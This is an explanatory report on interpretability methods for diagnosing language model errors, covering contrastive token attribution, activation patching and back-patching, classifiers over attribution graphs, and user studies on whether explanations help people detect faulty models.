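With the two tokens chosen, the researchers explain their logit difference, the same quantity that Yin and Neubig explained for shorter texts. They use AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for the kind of network behind most language models. It starts with the logit difference at the output and works backwards, dividing the score of each internal value among the values that produced it. If R_j is the score, or relevance, of value j in one layer and R_{i←j} is the part passed back to value i in the layer below, then

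R_j = Σ_i R_{i←j} and R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}.

For example, if a value with a relevance of 1.2 is the sum of two contributions, 2 and 1, the first source gets 0.8 and the second 0.4. In the husky classifier, which has only one layer, the procedure gives the same scores as gradient times input.

Language models also multiply values together and apply nonlinear functions, and AttnLRP has special rules for these operations. Software can compute the relevance scores by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. The total relevance isn't exactly the same in every layer, so the scores don't necessarily add up to the logit difference. Each prompt token is represented by many numbers, and adding their scores gives one score for the token. Colouring the tokens by score produces a heat-map, in which tokens with positive scores favoured the error and those with negative scores favoured the contrast token.

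An attribution graph shows the steps between the start and end of this process, which a heat-map leaves out. Each node is one token's internal representation at one layer, and each connection records how much relevance passes between two nodes. Tracing every node separately would be slow, so the researchers process several at once. For an input of 252 tokens, processing 16 at a time reduced the computing time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds, although the gain was smaller for long inputs. They then remove weak nodes and connections and keep only those that lead to the final prediction.

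### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then adds a comma. The comma is the error token, and the contrast token is "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should count strongly against the comma and so have a negative score. Its score is clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers classify this as underweighting a relevant token.

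This fits the error well, but "underweighting" can mean two things. The model may have ignored the word, or the word may have made a comma *more* likely by bringing up commas. The paper's appendix describes "not allowed" and "commas" as important in the same example, which fits the second possibility better. Deleting the instruction would test this. The comma's lead over "and" should barely change if the model ignored the instruction, and should shrink if the instruction made a comma more likely.

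The classification also partly restates the failure, since the model wouldn't have written the comma if the instruction had carried enough weight. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is more informative because it shows that a similar model can give the word the expected influence.

In a programming example, Qwen3-0.6B made the opposite mistake and gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. The task was to list the even digits between two numbers, a and b, in ascending order, and the examples in the prompt included a case where a was larger than b. The model started its range at a instead of the smaller number. The "(a" in the prompt had a high score in the heat-map, but it contributed much less in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-0.6B may have copied the order of the numbers in the prompt.

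In another example, the heat-map was little help. The prompt asked for two names for a tonic, in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening a bracket. The words about brackets counted against "First", yet its logit was still 5.25 higher than the bracket's. The attribution graph showed support for both options growing at similar rates until layer 16 of 28, where support for the bracket jumped from 6.72 to 14.0, but "First" gained more in the later layers and finished higher.

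The graph shows where in the network "First" began to score higher than the expected output, but there may be a simpler explanation. "First" comes immediately after the request in the prompt, so the model may just have kept copying. One could check this by changing that word in the prompt and seeing whether the output changes with it.

### Which failures the method explained

Two annotators examined the heat-maps and graphs and decided whether each one explained the failure. For IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat-map alone was enough in most cases. Underweighting relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In a set of 20 IFEval failures, underweighting was the only fault in 70% and occurred with overweighting of irrelevant tokens in another 25%.

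The graphs left many mathematics errors unexplained. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately "1.4", then added the digit 0 instead of 1. The prompt and preceding text contained all the information the model needed and nothing misleading. The error lies in how the model computed the power, which scores for whole tokens can't show. The researchers suggest tracing individual neurons, but leave this for future work. In another mathematics failure, most of the relevance led back to the marker that opens every text rather than to the reasoning. Such markers often receive very large scores, so the heat-maps leave them out when scaling the colours, and a reader could overlook this kind of influence.

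The annotators' judgements are the weakest part of this evidence. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on the type of fault in only 38.9% of 18 IFEval cases, 40.0% of five mathematics cases and 58.3% of 12 programming cases. With three types to choose from, random choices would agree about a third of the time. The paper reports agreement after the discussion only for 24 programming cases, where it rose to 83.3%. Shared criteria can make labels consistent without making them correct. Annotators also have to decide which words *should* have mattered, and the expected output makes some words look relevant in hindsight.

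The main pattern may not hold for every type of model. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that refine a whole answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The task was to combine several facts from the prompt. For each prompt token, the researchers subtracted its score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. In 69 failures, the resulting scores picked out the relevant facts as well as they did in 286 successes, so the models had found the right facts and still answered incorrectly. The models and tasks differ too much for this to contradict the results for Qwen3, but it shows that a model can fail without missing the relevant words.

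*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* also groups 23 of the harder failures by the shape of their attribution graphs. Grouping them by how relevance grew from layer to layer gave three groups, one of which had only three members. Grouping the same failures by where the relevance came from gave an unrelated result. The paper found no clear types of failure that software could detect from the graphs.

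### Larger models and further training

The researchers next gave the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B to models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The larger models usually preferred the contrast token, and the instructions in the prompt counted more strongly against the error. When a larger model didn't correct a failure, the scores barely changed. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons.

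Part of this result follows from the method itself. The scores add up to the logit difference, at least approximately, so if a model gives the contrast token the higher logit, some scores have to become more negative. The method doesn't determine which ones, so the shift in the scores for the instructions is informative. But the scores for the rest of the prompt and the answer so far also became more negative, so the improvement didn't come from the instructions alone.

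The researchers repeated the analysis on saved versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, using failures from an early stage of its training on example answers. The logit differences fell as training continued, and the largest change in the scores came soon after that early stage. Because the researchers chose examples that the early version got wrong, later versions would probably have done better on them even without general improvement. Tracking examples that the early version got right would show whether training also introduced new errors.

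### Testing the heat-maps by masking

To check whether the highest-scoring tokens supported the error, the researchers masked them one after another, starting with the highest, until the error token was no longer the model's top prediction. They did this for 60 failures from all four benchmarks and compared AttnLRP with two other methods.

| Method | Average number of masked tokens | Failures in which the model left the error token |
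| --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another version of relevance propagation | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that both versions of relevance propagation find tokens that the error depends on, and that they do this better than plain gradients. The difference between the two versions is small. The contrast with plain gradients is similar for the "no commas" prompt, where plain gradients gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

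But "fix rate", the paper's name for the last column, overstates what the test measures. The test checks only whether the model stops choosing the error token, not whether it gives the right answer. Suppose the logits in the train example are 5.0 for "15", 4.5 for "35" and 3.5 for "25". If masking a word lowers "15" to 4.0 and leaves the others unchanged, the failure counts as fixed, although the model would now write "35". A stricter test would mask the same tokens, let the model finish its answer and check whether that answer is correct.

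Masking can also remove words that the task requires. Without the "85" in the question, the model might no longer write "15", but it couldn't work out the right answer either. The researchers suggest using the heat-maps to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite. That may be useful, but the masking test doesn't show that it would work, because rewording a prompt is different from masking it.

### Other contrast tokens

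Many errors have more than one possible correction. After "golden halls", for example, the model could have written "and", "where" or a full stop. The researchers picked 12 failures at random and tried three additional contrast tokens for each. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This suggests that the choice between reasonable corrections often has little effect on the explanation, which agrees with Yin and Neubig's finding that similar contrast tokens give similar explanations.

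However, the check covers only the positive scores, while the paper's main finding is about relevant words whose scores aren't negative enough. Those scores are the most likely to depend on the contrast token, and the paper doesn't report how much they changed. Some overlap is also inevitable because every pair for a given failure has the same error token.

A single contrast token also understates how close the model was to a correct answer when several correct wordings share the probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied answers in which the model gave the correct concept a total probability of at least 0.2. In Qwen3.5-9B, 128 such answers were wrong from the first token and 840 were right. The correct concept's probability was less concentrated on one token in the wrong answers than in the right ones, so a token from a competing concept could be chosen instead.

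### Larger systems and earlier causes

Citing limited computing resources, the researchers applied AttnLRP only to models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the failures in their main analysis of the four benchmarks came from models with 0.6 and 4 billion. Larger models may fail in other ways, particularly on simple instructions such as avoiding commas, which larger models often followed in the researchers' comparison. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to models that companies offer only as a service.

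For most of the answers, the researchers also switched off the reasoning text that Qwen3 can write before it responds. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval failures, 16 kept the same classification, four had different tokens to compare, and one answer never ended. Long reasoning is harder to analyse because a model can make a mistake and then correct it, so the first wrong token may not be the decisive one.

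No one seems to have directly replicated *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* yet. The closest later study, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it browsed live websites, where it was supposed to choose each action from a list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. It often tried to use a search box that the page didn't have, apparently because it had settled on searching.

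Here the error token would be in the name of the missing search box. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could distinguish valid from invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. The first visible mistake may therefore come after the model has in effect chosen a bad plan. Comparing two tokens at the error can still show what made the model favour the missing search box over an existing link, but it may be more useful to ask why the model planned to search at all, and that plan may not correspond to any single token.

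## Comparing internal activations in failing and correct runs

The attribution graphs in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* trace a logit difference backwards through a single failing run. If the model gets a very similar input right, researchers can instead compare the two runs and experiment on the differences. The main technique is activation patching, in which they copy an internal value (an activation) from one run into the other and measure how the output changes.

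### Copying one activation

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token position, and every layer updates these lists. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Activation patching usually replaces the output of one attention head or MLP.

Suppose a model completes "The train takes 85 minutes, which is 1 hour and" with "15" instead of "25", but completes "The film lasts 85 minutes, which is 1 hour and" correctly. The prompts are a good match because they have the same expected output. If they also have the same number of tokens, every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. The procedure is then:

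1. Run the model on the film prompt, save its activations and record D_correct, the logit of "15" minus the logit of "25".
2. Run the model on the train prompt and record the same difference, D_fail.
3. Run the train prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the film run. The later layers compute their values as usual from the changed one. Record the new difference, D_patched.
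4. Repeat the third step for other components and positions.

The share of the difference that a patch restores is

restored = (D_fail − D_patched) / (D_fail − D_correct).

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the whole difference. If D_fail is 1.2 and D_correct is -2.0, the denominator is 3.2. Four patches might give these results:

| Activation copied from the film run | D_patched | Restored |
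| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 5 MLP, at "85" | 1.2 | 0 |
| Layer 12 attention head, at the last token | -1.2 | 0.75 |
| Layer 18 attention head, at the last token | 2.0 | -0.25 |
| Everything after the final layer, at the last token | -2.0 | 1 |

A patch puts "25" ahead of "15" if it restores more than 1.2/3.2, or 0.375, so patching the layer 12 head alone is enough to reverse the order. The layer 18 head has a negative score because patching in its output from the correct run makes the error worse. The result in the last row would be the same for any model, since the logits depend only on the values after the final layer. High scores near the end of the network may therefore show only that the patch copied the finished answer.

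### How the matched input changes the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on such choices. Their two prompts usually have different correct answers. For example, they copy activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the model then answers "Paris". Since "Rome" is the correct answer to the second prompt, this experiment shows where the model handles a fact but doesn't explain a mistake. Researchers face the same choices when the second run is a real failure.

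Some earlier researchers had made the second prompt by adding random noise to the tokens for "The Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching several neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which had supported a theory about where such models recall facts. With a different landmark, the peak almost disappeared. The highest values were two to five times as large with noise as with a different landmark.

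Zhang and Nanda also used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", patching missed most of the name movers. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two runs, so different pairs of prompts test different parts of the model.

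Noise may also disrupt the model's normal operation. On ordinary prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. With noise, their attention split between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after added noise.

A real failing input avoids the noise problem, but researchers can't choose how it differs from the inputs the model gets right. The film prompt can show only what changes when a film replaces a train, so repeating the experiment with several matched inputs is worthwhile.

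### How the measure changes the result

Researchers sometimes measure the probability of the expected output instead of the logit difference. This can hide components that make the right answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely, and Zhang and Nanda found both using the logit difference but only one using probability. This problem can also arise when a model is confidently wrong, because the expected output then has a probability near 0.

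The measure can also change where an effect appears. In the landmark test with swapped names, the last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, though they tested only models with up to 6 billion weights.

A component can push towards the wrong output without being faulty. GPT-2 small performs this task well even with the two heads that push against the right name. A head that favours the wrong output in a failing run may do the same in thousands of correct ones.

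Patching components one at a time is slow because each test requires another run, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Relevance propagation can score all of them in one forward and one backward pass, so it could provide a shortlist for patching. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared such methods by using them to explain the logit difference between a singular and a plural verb. AttnLRP ranked the verb's subject among the top two tokens for 88% of sentences on Llama-3.2-1B, but for 71% on GPT-2 small, where another method reached 87%. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference between models. They also tested the methods only on correct predictions and scored only input tokens, so a different method could be best for locating an error inside a model.

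### Two-step questions

Some of the clearest experiments on real errors use questions that require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then retrieve Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested whether models fail because they retrieve the first fact too late, after the layers that could have retrieved the second.

The researchers used a variation called back-patching, which needs no matched input. They ran a prompt, saved the internal representation at one token in a later layer, then ran the same prompt again, inserting that representation at the same token in an earlier layer. This lets the model process the representation further. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers this corrected when they patched either the token at the end of the first step's description ("*Imagine*" in the example) or the last token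 of the prompt.

| Model | End of the first step | End of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2 | 61.8 |

These models often had enough information to answer correctly, which their wrong answers alone wouldn't have shown. The percentages are probably too high, though, because they appear to count an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 40 layers has 780 pairs. Making the same number of random edits would show how many of these corrections are due to luck.

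The experiment also doesn't establish the cause. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that the early layers recall the later fact too weakly, and that back-patching compensates by strengthening that recall. On this view, information need not arrive too late for the model to fail. One could test this by amplifying the relevant signal in the early layers without moving anything from a later one. If that corrected as many answers as back-patching, this explanation would be more plausible. Writing out the intermediate step also helps, but both explanations can account for that, since the written name is then available from the first layer.

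### 9.11, 9.8 and unfamiliar names

Researchers can also switch a component off instead of copying its value from another run. In 2024, the non-profit research lab Transluce did this with Monitor, a tool for inspecting a model's neurons, after Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Neurons connected with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses influenced the answer, and the model could answer correctly once such neurons were off. These associations might explain the error, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

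A plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and a language model wrote the neurons' descriptions. Zhang and Nanda warn that switching components off or adding noise can put a model in a state it never encountered in training. Comparing 9.11 with 9.80 would be a useful matched test if the model gets it right. If the date and verse neurons are just as active there, their activity alone can't explain the mistake.

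In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gives made-up answers about people. They found features that make the model decline to answer by default, and others that suppress this refusal when a name is familiar. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, played, the model declined to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one that he hadn't written. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote.

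The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. This is good evidence that the mechanism can produce invented answers, but weaker evidence that it caused the mistake about Karpathy, since other faults could have the same result.

### Comparing correct and incorrect reasoning steps

Matched pairs explain one error at a time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) instead looked for differences between thousands of correct and incorrect steps in the written working of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model was solving logical expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), arithmetic expressions and math word problems from GSM8K.

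Their method has four stages:

1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using features that people can interpret more easily. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
2. At the end of each reasoning step, trace the most probable outputs back through these features to the input tokens. This gives an attribution graph.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and how densely they are connected. Include the probability of the most likely next token.
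4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

Labelling the steps was difficult because a step can be valid arithmetic but use a wrong number from an earlier step, and people often disagreed about such cases. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first error in each answer. For logic and arithmetic, they kept a step only if a program and a larger language model gave it the same label. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model's labels.

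The table gives the AUROC for each kind of problem. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first column of scores is for the best of ten simpler methods, which used the output probabilities or the model's internal values.

| Tested on | Best simpler method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
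| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, and problem difficulty doesn't fully explain the classifier's success. Harder problems produce more errors, so the classifier could have been recognising difficulty instead, but it kept its lead on arithmetic expressions with the same number of operations.

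Its advantage over reading the internal values directly is less certain. Simple classifiers trained on those values scored between 0.53 and 0.56, although similar ones have done much better in other studies of errors, including the one on web-browsing agents. For logic and GSM8K, the classifiers in this comparison worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had done any real computation, which suggests the comparison was weak.

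Transfer between tasks was poor. Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to logic, beat the best simpler method, and two scored below 0.5. Training on all three tasks together worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K, but not as well for logic as training on logic alone. These results show no sign of a general pattern that marks faulty reasoning, and they come from a single model.

Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so most warnings would be false alarms. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier has to flag 37% of the correct steps, or about 32 correct steps for every error it catches. It also requires a graph for every step, so it takes far more computation than the simpler methods. Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument, not as a practical way to check answers.

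Part of the signal was present before the model wrote the faulty step, as with the web-browsing agent's invented actions. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step instead, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 for arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 for logic, but didn't change for GSM8K.

A related approach analyzes the network of attention between tokens instead of features. *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* cites evidence that mathematical properties of this network can separate valid from invalid reasoning. The paper then examines whether a network linking similar sentences in the written answer contains a comparable signal. Such a signal could be used to check models whose weights are private, but it wouldn't reveal what happened inside them.

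### Changing a feature to correct a step

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct two errors. In one, the model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

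The other expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model computed 41, then subtracted it from -1 and answered -42. This time the researchers amplified a feature associated with multiplication, and the model multiplied 41 by -1 instead.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the patterns they found are causally involved in errors. These two examples show that changing the features can change the answer, but they don't establish how often the classifier identifies the right feature. Because the multiplication feature is in the last layer, close to the output, suppressing it may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", without affecting whatever made it choose the wrong operation.

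### When patching finds the wrong component

Patching a component can restore the right answer even if that component wasn't at fault. Suppose the model's layer 5 MLP converts minutes wrongly in both the train and film examples. The model gets the film right only because its layer 12 head supplies a common film length learned in training, 1 hour and 25 minutes. Patching then gives the faulty MLP a score of 0, because its output is the same in both runs, and gives the head 0.75. The head was working properly, and copying its output only compensated for the MLP's error.

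Changing the prompt that receives the patch can show whether the patch corrects the conversion or just supplies an answer. For example, the expected output for "The train takes 95 minutes, which is 1 hour and" is "35". If the model writes "25" after the head's output is copied into this prompt, the patch is just supplying an answer. Using other matched inputs also helps, because a head that recalls film lengths should have little effect when the matched input is about a lecture.

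Copying in the opposite direction, from the failing run into the correct one, shows whether the film run needed the head's output to get the right answer. In this example it did, so the copy would cause the error even though the head isn't faulty. An effect in both directions is therefore stronger evidence that a component matters, but it doesn't show that the component is broken.

Backup components cause the opposite problem, because they can make a real cause look unimportant. "Interpretability in the Wild" found that other heads in GPT-2 small take over when the main name mover heads are switched off. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the lead of "15" over "25". If switching it off causes a previously inactive backup head to add 1.7, the lead falls by only 0.3. To detect this, one can switch off the first head again while holding the later heads at their values from the original failing run.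 The lead should now fall by the full 2.0.

Patching several components together can also reveal a backup, but the joint effect is harder to interpret. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with noise, patching three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. A large joint effect therefore doesn't show that each component in the group is important. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

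It also helps to test a successful correction on other inputs. One could set the multiplication feature to zero in many similar errors and in steps where multiplying is right. If this corrects the errors but also disrupts the correct multiplications, the feature is a normal part of the model that became active at the wrong time, and whatever activated it caused the errors.

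## Whether these explanations help people find and fix errors

Switching off a feature and rerunning the model can show whether that feature affects an error, but a person still has to interpret the result and decide what to do. Developers can usually get the expected output from a labelled test set or a failed test. Users often have only their own expectation, which may be wrong, and they may not know there is an error to explain.

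How much an explanation helps depends on whether the person reading it knows the correct output. A developer who knows that the photograph shows a husky can ask why the classifier output "wolf" and use the answer to change the training data. A hiker with the same classifier on her phone can't retrain it and can only decide whether to believe its answer. If she expected "husky", then either she or the classifier is wrong, and comparing the two outputs doesn't show which. If she had no expectation, an explanation that cites snow may be her only clue to the error, and only if she realises that snow is poor evidence.

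### Four kinds of success

Researchers have measured several kinds of success, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Here is how each would look for the husky classifier:

| Outcome | Possible test |
| --- | --- |
| Liking the explanation | Rate its usefulness from 1 to 5 |
| Predicting the model | Say what the classifier will output for a husky on sand |
| Naming the cause | Say why it labelled this husky "wolf" |
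| Repairing the error | Change the training data, retrain, and test the classifier on new huskies in snow |

People can find an explanation useful without getting much better at predicting the model's output. In Yin and Neubig's user study, naming a foil led students to call many more explanations useful but barely improved their predictions of GPT-2's output. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* cites a similar result for heat-maps, which helped people understand an image classifier's behaviour but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

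Many studies instead measure whether people trust a model or would recommend it, which tests none of the four directly. Someone can reject a faulty model for the right reason, for a wrong reason or out of general caution. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a related test in which people choose between two models, only one of which has a bug. The test is easy to score, but people who guess will be right half the time.

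### What people want when the output surprises them

Miller's survey suggests that software should give the reason for an output the user expected, but compare an unexpected output with the one the user expected. In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), Riveiro and Thill tested this rule with 181 people, who saw a text classifier's outputs and an explanation of each. "Factual" explanations gave the reason for the output, while "counterfactual" ones gave the reason for that output instead of another, which this report calls contrastive explanation.

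Factual explanations were appropriate when the output matched people's expectations, but neither factual nor contrastive explanations seemed appropriate when it didn't. The contrastive explanations did seem to contain some of what people needed, which suggests that a comparison is insufficient rather than useless. Even if software correctly guesses the output a user expected, it may not give them the explanation they need when they are surprised.

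In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill asked people which explanation they would prefer in various scenarios with a text classifier. One group chose from a list and the other answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred to know which input features had led to it.

When the output was unexpected, the answers depended on how the researchers asked. People who chose from a list agreed less, while those who wrote freely slightly favoured explanations of how the system's internal workings had produced the output. A list can suggest explanations people wouldn't have thought to request, and people writing freely tend to give whatever comes to mind first. Both methods also measure only preferences, and a surprised user may not know which explanation would reveal the fault.

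### Spotting a planted fault

In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 husky and wolf study, LIME's explanations raised the number of students who mentioned snow from 12 to 25 out of 27. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each answer counted. The students who mentioned snow at first had also suggested other patterns, so the explanations probably made them more certain as well. But the researchers had asked directly for the cause of the model's predictions, which invited the students to look for a pattern.

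In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to choose between two classifiers that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The researchers had trained both on newsgroup posts, in which irrelevant words often predicted the topic. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers had removed many such words before training one of the classifiers.

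The original classifier scored 94.0% on other newsgroup posts and the cleaned one 88.6%, but on web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. Anyone who relied on the newsgroup scores would have picked the wrong classifier. Four groups of 100 people saw explanations of up to six documents, and all four groups were good at picking the cleaned classifier. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done by reading the documents and predictions alone.

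People did less well in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where 54 participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models they judged:

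| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated gradients maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on the background didn't highlight what they had expected. Some still recommended that model, and with integrated gradients its median rating was the same as the sound model's. Maps can reveal this kind of fault. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, and the maps clearly highlighted the backgrounds. So people may not act on a fault even when an explanation shows its cause.

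Participants rejected the model with wrong training labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, and less because of the maps. The researchers note that participants may have relied on the predictions because the task was to recognise dogs, and that people might rely on them less in a field they don't know.

### Faults that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can spot a fault they aren't looking for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on misleading cues. Participants then rated a dog-breed classifier on the same scale from 1 to 5.

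Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat-maps. Others saw the most influential training examples, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, matters to a class. A comparison group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
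| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV can only test a concept that someone has named, so it is most useful once a person suspects the cause. Without a warning, each explanation still lowered the faulty model's median from 4 to 3. But the influential training examples also lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3, so the drop may reflect general caution.

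Heat-maps can also raise false alarms. In a separate test, the researchers added a small text tag to images and measured how closely each heat-map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, treating similarity above 0.75 as high. On dog photographs, the similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for classifiers that relied on the tag, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for classifiers that didn't. The plain gradient method even scored higher for the classifier that didn't rely on the tag.

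*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score any type of method on this task. A good score would mean that the explanations contain the necessary information, but people may still not use it, as happened with the participants who overlooked the background.

Developers with labelled errors are in a better position than these participants, who had to judge a whole model. If most of the misclassified huskies are standing in snow, that alone suggests testing snow as the cause. The 2022 paper recommends testing a suspected cue on inputs that contain it and, for heat-maps, explaining the class associated with it. For the husky, that class is the wrong output, "wolf".

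### When examples make a mistake look reasonable

Some explanations justify a prediction by showing similar training examples. If a classifier labels a badly drawn 3 as a 5, the explanation might show training images of 5s that resemble the drawing. A reader can see why the classifier made the mistake, but may also start to think that the drawing really is a 5.

*Play MNIST For Me!* describes an experiment in which Kenny, Quinn and Keane tested explanations of this kind. People judged whether a digit classifier's answers were correct, with or without examples. The researchers chose the images so that 20% of the answers were wrong, although the classifier's real error rate was about 1%. The examples made errors seem less wrong, as they did in the paper's own study, but had no effect on how people judged correct answers.

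The examples didn't change people's trust in the classifier or their satisfaction with it. Kenny and colleagues suggest that people may have found a 20% error rate unacceptable whatever the explanation. If so, examples might do more harm with an accurate classifier, because its users would rarely see errors that make them suspicious.

A more favourable reading is that some of these errors are understandable. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, each participant judged 24 misclassified photographs, each shown with a similar training image, plus eight correctly classified ones as attention checks. Half the misclassified photographs also had a box around the important region. For ambiguous photographs in one set, the average correctness rating was 3.04 with the box and 2.83 without it. If a photograph shows both a pie and lemons, a higher rating for "lemon"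 may be fair. But it would be a problem if the box also raised ratings for clear errors, so studies should report ambiguous and clear cases separately.

### Explaining the difference from a person's likely choice

Software can also predict which answer a person would have given and use that as the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 628 people. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, gets little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

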